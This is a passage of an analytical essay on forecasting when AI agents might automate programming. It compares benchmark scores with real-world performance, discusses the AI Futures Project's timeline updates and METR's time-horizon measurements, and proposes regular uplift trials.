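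If practice does improve more slowly, the delay also grows over time. At SWE-bench Pro's pace, a score would rise from 80% to 90% in 2.5 months. Practice, starting at 40% and improving a third as fast, would take 24 months to reach 90%. It would lag behind the score by 16.5 months at 80% and by about 21.5 months at 90%.

Most disagreements have several causes, and only the part of the gap that comes from the job being harder than the benchmark should count towards the delay. Suppose a forecaster compares a benchmark score of 80% with a merge rate of 35%. Without broken tasks, the score would be 70%, and without selection effects, the merge rate would be 45%. The full gap is 2.01 in log-odds, which would take 6.2 months to close at SWE-bench Pro's pace. The part due to the harder job is 1.05, or 3.2 months. A forecaster who attributed the whole gap to the job would estimate a delay nearly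 twice as long as it should be.

### Work that remains after the tests pass

Even if agents succeeded as often in practice as on the benchmark, programming would not necessarily be automated. Somebody would still have to decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it.

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes that would each take an engineer an hour by hand. It gets 95 right, but nobody knows in advance which five are wrong, so the engineer reviews all 100, at 20 minutes each, and redoes the five faulty ones. That takes about 38 hours instead of 100, a speedup of 2.6. If the agent improves to 99%, the total falls only to about 34 hours, because nearly all of that time is review.

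The gain is much larger if the engineer can stop reviewing. At $100 an hour, a 20-minute review costs about $33. With a 5% failure rate, skipping it saves money only if an average fault costs less than $33/0.05, or about $670. At a 1% failure rate, that limit rises to about $3,300. A firm might accept that risk for an internal dashboard but not for a payment system. Raising the success rate from 95% to 99% hardly changes the engineer's speed while reviews continue, but it can greatly increase the share of work that needs no review.

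Benchmark tasks also come with a written description of what to do. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog distinguishes between a programmer who plans a component and hands it to an AI, and a manager who asks an AI for a system to do something. In the second case the AI also has to do the planning, so evidence that programmers work faster with AI does not show that a company could manage without them.

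AI companies still divide the work this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a model. OpenAI expects its overall progress to rise more slowly than the amount of code it produces and the number of experiments it runs.

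### From time horizons to an Automated Coder

The most detailed public forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. The group forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Human engineers could still be useful at that point, and the company might prefer to have both.

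The group originally extrapolated METR's time horizon until it reached the length they thought an Automated Coder would need. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and had cut the required horizon at 80% reliability from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

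The date also depends heavily on the assumption that the trend will speed up. The 80% horizon reached three hours in April. If a year means 2,000 working hours, the horizon would have to double about 9.4 times to reach it. At four months per doubling, that would take until mid-2029, a year later than Kokotajlo's median. The group itself lists two major weaknesses of the method: people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate, and nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

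In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a year-long horizon is necessary. People can usually split a year-long software project into pieces that take a few weeks each. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because splitting up a project cleanly can take months and people benefit from understanding the whole.

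METR is also running short of tasks that are hard enough to measure the horizon. In January, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and by March Cotra had raised the December prediction to more than 100 hours. Human times are less reliable for long tasks, because METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

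*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but were weaker where the work required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. A forecast based only on tasks that a program can grade would miss this weakness.

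### Forecasts based on uplift and revenue

Partly because of these problems, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods in August. Their favourite extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If *U* is the present uplift, *A* the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives, and *d* the doubling time in months, the wait is

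*d* × log₂((*A* − 1)/(*U* − 1)).

The first row of the table uses Kokotajlo's median estimates. Each of the others changes one of them.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift at arrival | Wait from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
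| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The second row uses the smallest speedup in METR's follow-up trial, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound. The third uses the average from Anthropic's April staff survey. Using the survey figure instead of the trial figure makes the date about two and a half years earlier. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 delays it by only about four months, so measuring present uplift better would help far more than agreeing on the threshold.

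The doubling time is also based on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The AI Futures Project gets a doubling time of about two months from these figures, then lengthens it to 3.5 months because the newer model was unusually far above Anthropic's trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues. The surveys also covered different people, with the first limited to 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code.

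Kokotajlo argues that staff may exaggerate, but that this would distort the doubling time only if the exaggeration had grown. That is true if people overstate the gain (uplift minus 1) by a constant factor, but not if they overstate their speed by a constant factor. In METR's first trial, the ratio of perceived to measured speed was 1.5. Dividing both survey figures by 1.5 gives 0.83 and 2.67. The first figure is then a slowdown, so the formula can't produce a doubling time.

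The revenue method assumes that the leading AI company's revenue grows exponentially with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters then guess how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power goes to customers instead of research.

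All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement deserves less weight than agreement among three independent forecasts, because the same people chose the parameters for each method. They tried not to look at the results as they chose, but admit they may have been subconsciously biased. Eli Lifland also saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

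The forecast changed again within three months. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The main reason was METR's October assessment of Anthropic, which they used to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November.

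This update relies more on benchmarks than it may seem to, because METR used them to estimate the pace. If progress on messier work is slower, the acceleration will be overstated too. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation.

### Measured horizons inside OpenAI and Google

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based forecasts with company data on real work. Naam used scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the 80% time horizons of OpenAI's and Google's models. The estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI observed on its internal tasks and 41 times the one Google observed. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

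A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If each doubling takes four months, performance on real work would be 20 months behind the benchmark. At METR's older pace of seven months, it would be almost three years behind. If Naam is right that performance on real work is also improving more slowly, the lag will keep growing, and adding a fixed delay to a forecast won't be enough.

The choice of 80% reliability makes the gap look especially wide. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents were 80% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from the same OpenAI data that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was less than halved on tasks at least ten times longer, so many failures in real work apparently have little to do with task length.

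Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone. If 15% of them were, an agent would have to solve 94% of the others to be 80% reliable overall. The benchmark horizons in the comparison are also estimated from a general index instead of measured directly. These problems could shrink the gap considerably, but they would have to be very large to remove it.

The average also doesn't show how much results differ between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. Applying one discount to all programming would greatly underestimate the agents on the first kind of work and overestimate them on the second.

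### Did discounting benchmarks make forecasts too slow?

Sceptics of benchmarks have to explain why so many recent forecasts were too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in October, including Todd's own. AI experts expected slower progress than occurred, and the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) expected even slower progress. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

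| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
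| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

Discounting coding benchmarks as evidence about programmers' jobs can't explain the first three misses, because these were forecasts of the scores themselves. Todd gives two better explanations. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, these steps are 0.71 and 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20.

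Forecasts of outcomes outside benchmarks were closer than forecasts of benchmark scores. The forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro missed by 1.3 in log-odds, and the outcome came a year early, while the forecast for AI-assisted work missed by less than 0.4. If forecasters had known the benchmark scores in advance, some might have predicted effects on employment that did not happen. Their score forecasts were too low, which may have partly made up for discounting too little when they inferred effects on employment from scores.

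Discounting benchmark scores made forecasts worse in mathematics. Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new than there turned out to be, and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems in September 2026. The median forecast in a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers had been about 2054. Mathematicians can check a new proof the same way they check a known one, so skill on the benchmark carried over well to new problems. Much of a programmer's job, such as deciding what a client needs, has no comparable check.

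Todd's verdict is also too sweeping for forecasts one year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual) and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. The failures Todd reports are also not independent, because a forecaster who wrongly expected the faster trend to fade would have missed on nearly every question.

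Adding a delay would have worked well for forecasts that were too fast. Todd notes that company leaders' six-month predictions would have done pretty well if readers had allowed six to 18 months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that events had moved at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 75%, the Automated Coder that *AI 2027* expected at the start of 2027 would arrive around the middle of that year.

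### Regular tests of uplift

In a LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one commenter calls uplift studies the most notable alternative to METR's trend, if they produce a solid series to extrapolate. No such series exists yet, because the pay, participants and tools in METR's trials changed between rounds, and surveys rely on what people believe.

An ongoing test could compare each new model with the one before it. Engineers would do the same set of tasks, with half of them randomly assigned to the new model and half to the old one, as in METR's pilot with a single task, so nobody would have to work without AI. No engineer should see a task twice, and reviewers who don't know which model was used should grade the finished work, since a faster engineer may be doing a worse job.

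If two groups of engineers each did 50 tasks of about an hour at $150 an hour, their time would cost $15,000 per release. That is cheap, but the estimate would be imprecise. If times varied as much as in METR's first trial, which had 246 tasks, a measured speedup of 1.3 would have a 95% interval of about 1.02 to 1.66. Four such speedups in a row would multiply to 2.9, with an interval of about 1.8 to 4.6. Several hundred tasks per release would give forecasters a much more useful trend and still cost far less than training a model.

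Fixed tasks also become outdated. Companies train their models on work that is common and easy to check, so the test would gradually overstate the gain on everything else. Organisers could keep the tasks secret, replace some each round, and repeat enough old ones to compare results across rounds. They should include vague requests and changes to large existing projects as well as clearly defined, self-contained problems. To estimate uplift over working without AI, they could reuse old tasks that researchers have already timed people doing, though many of these are now too easy for agents.

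Comparing an engineer who uses AI with the same AI working alone would address automation more directly. If the engineer's version is clearly better, the engineer still contributes something, however high the AI's benchmark score. If reviewers find no difference across many kinds of work, including work that began with a vague request, a firm has good reason to try working without the engineer. Testing novices and experts with the same AI would also show whether programming skill still improves the result or whether describing the goal is enough.
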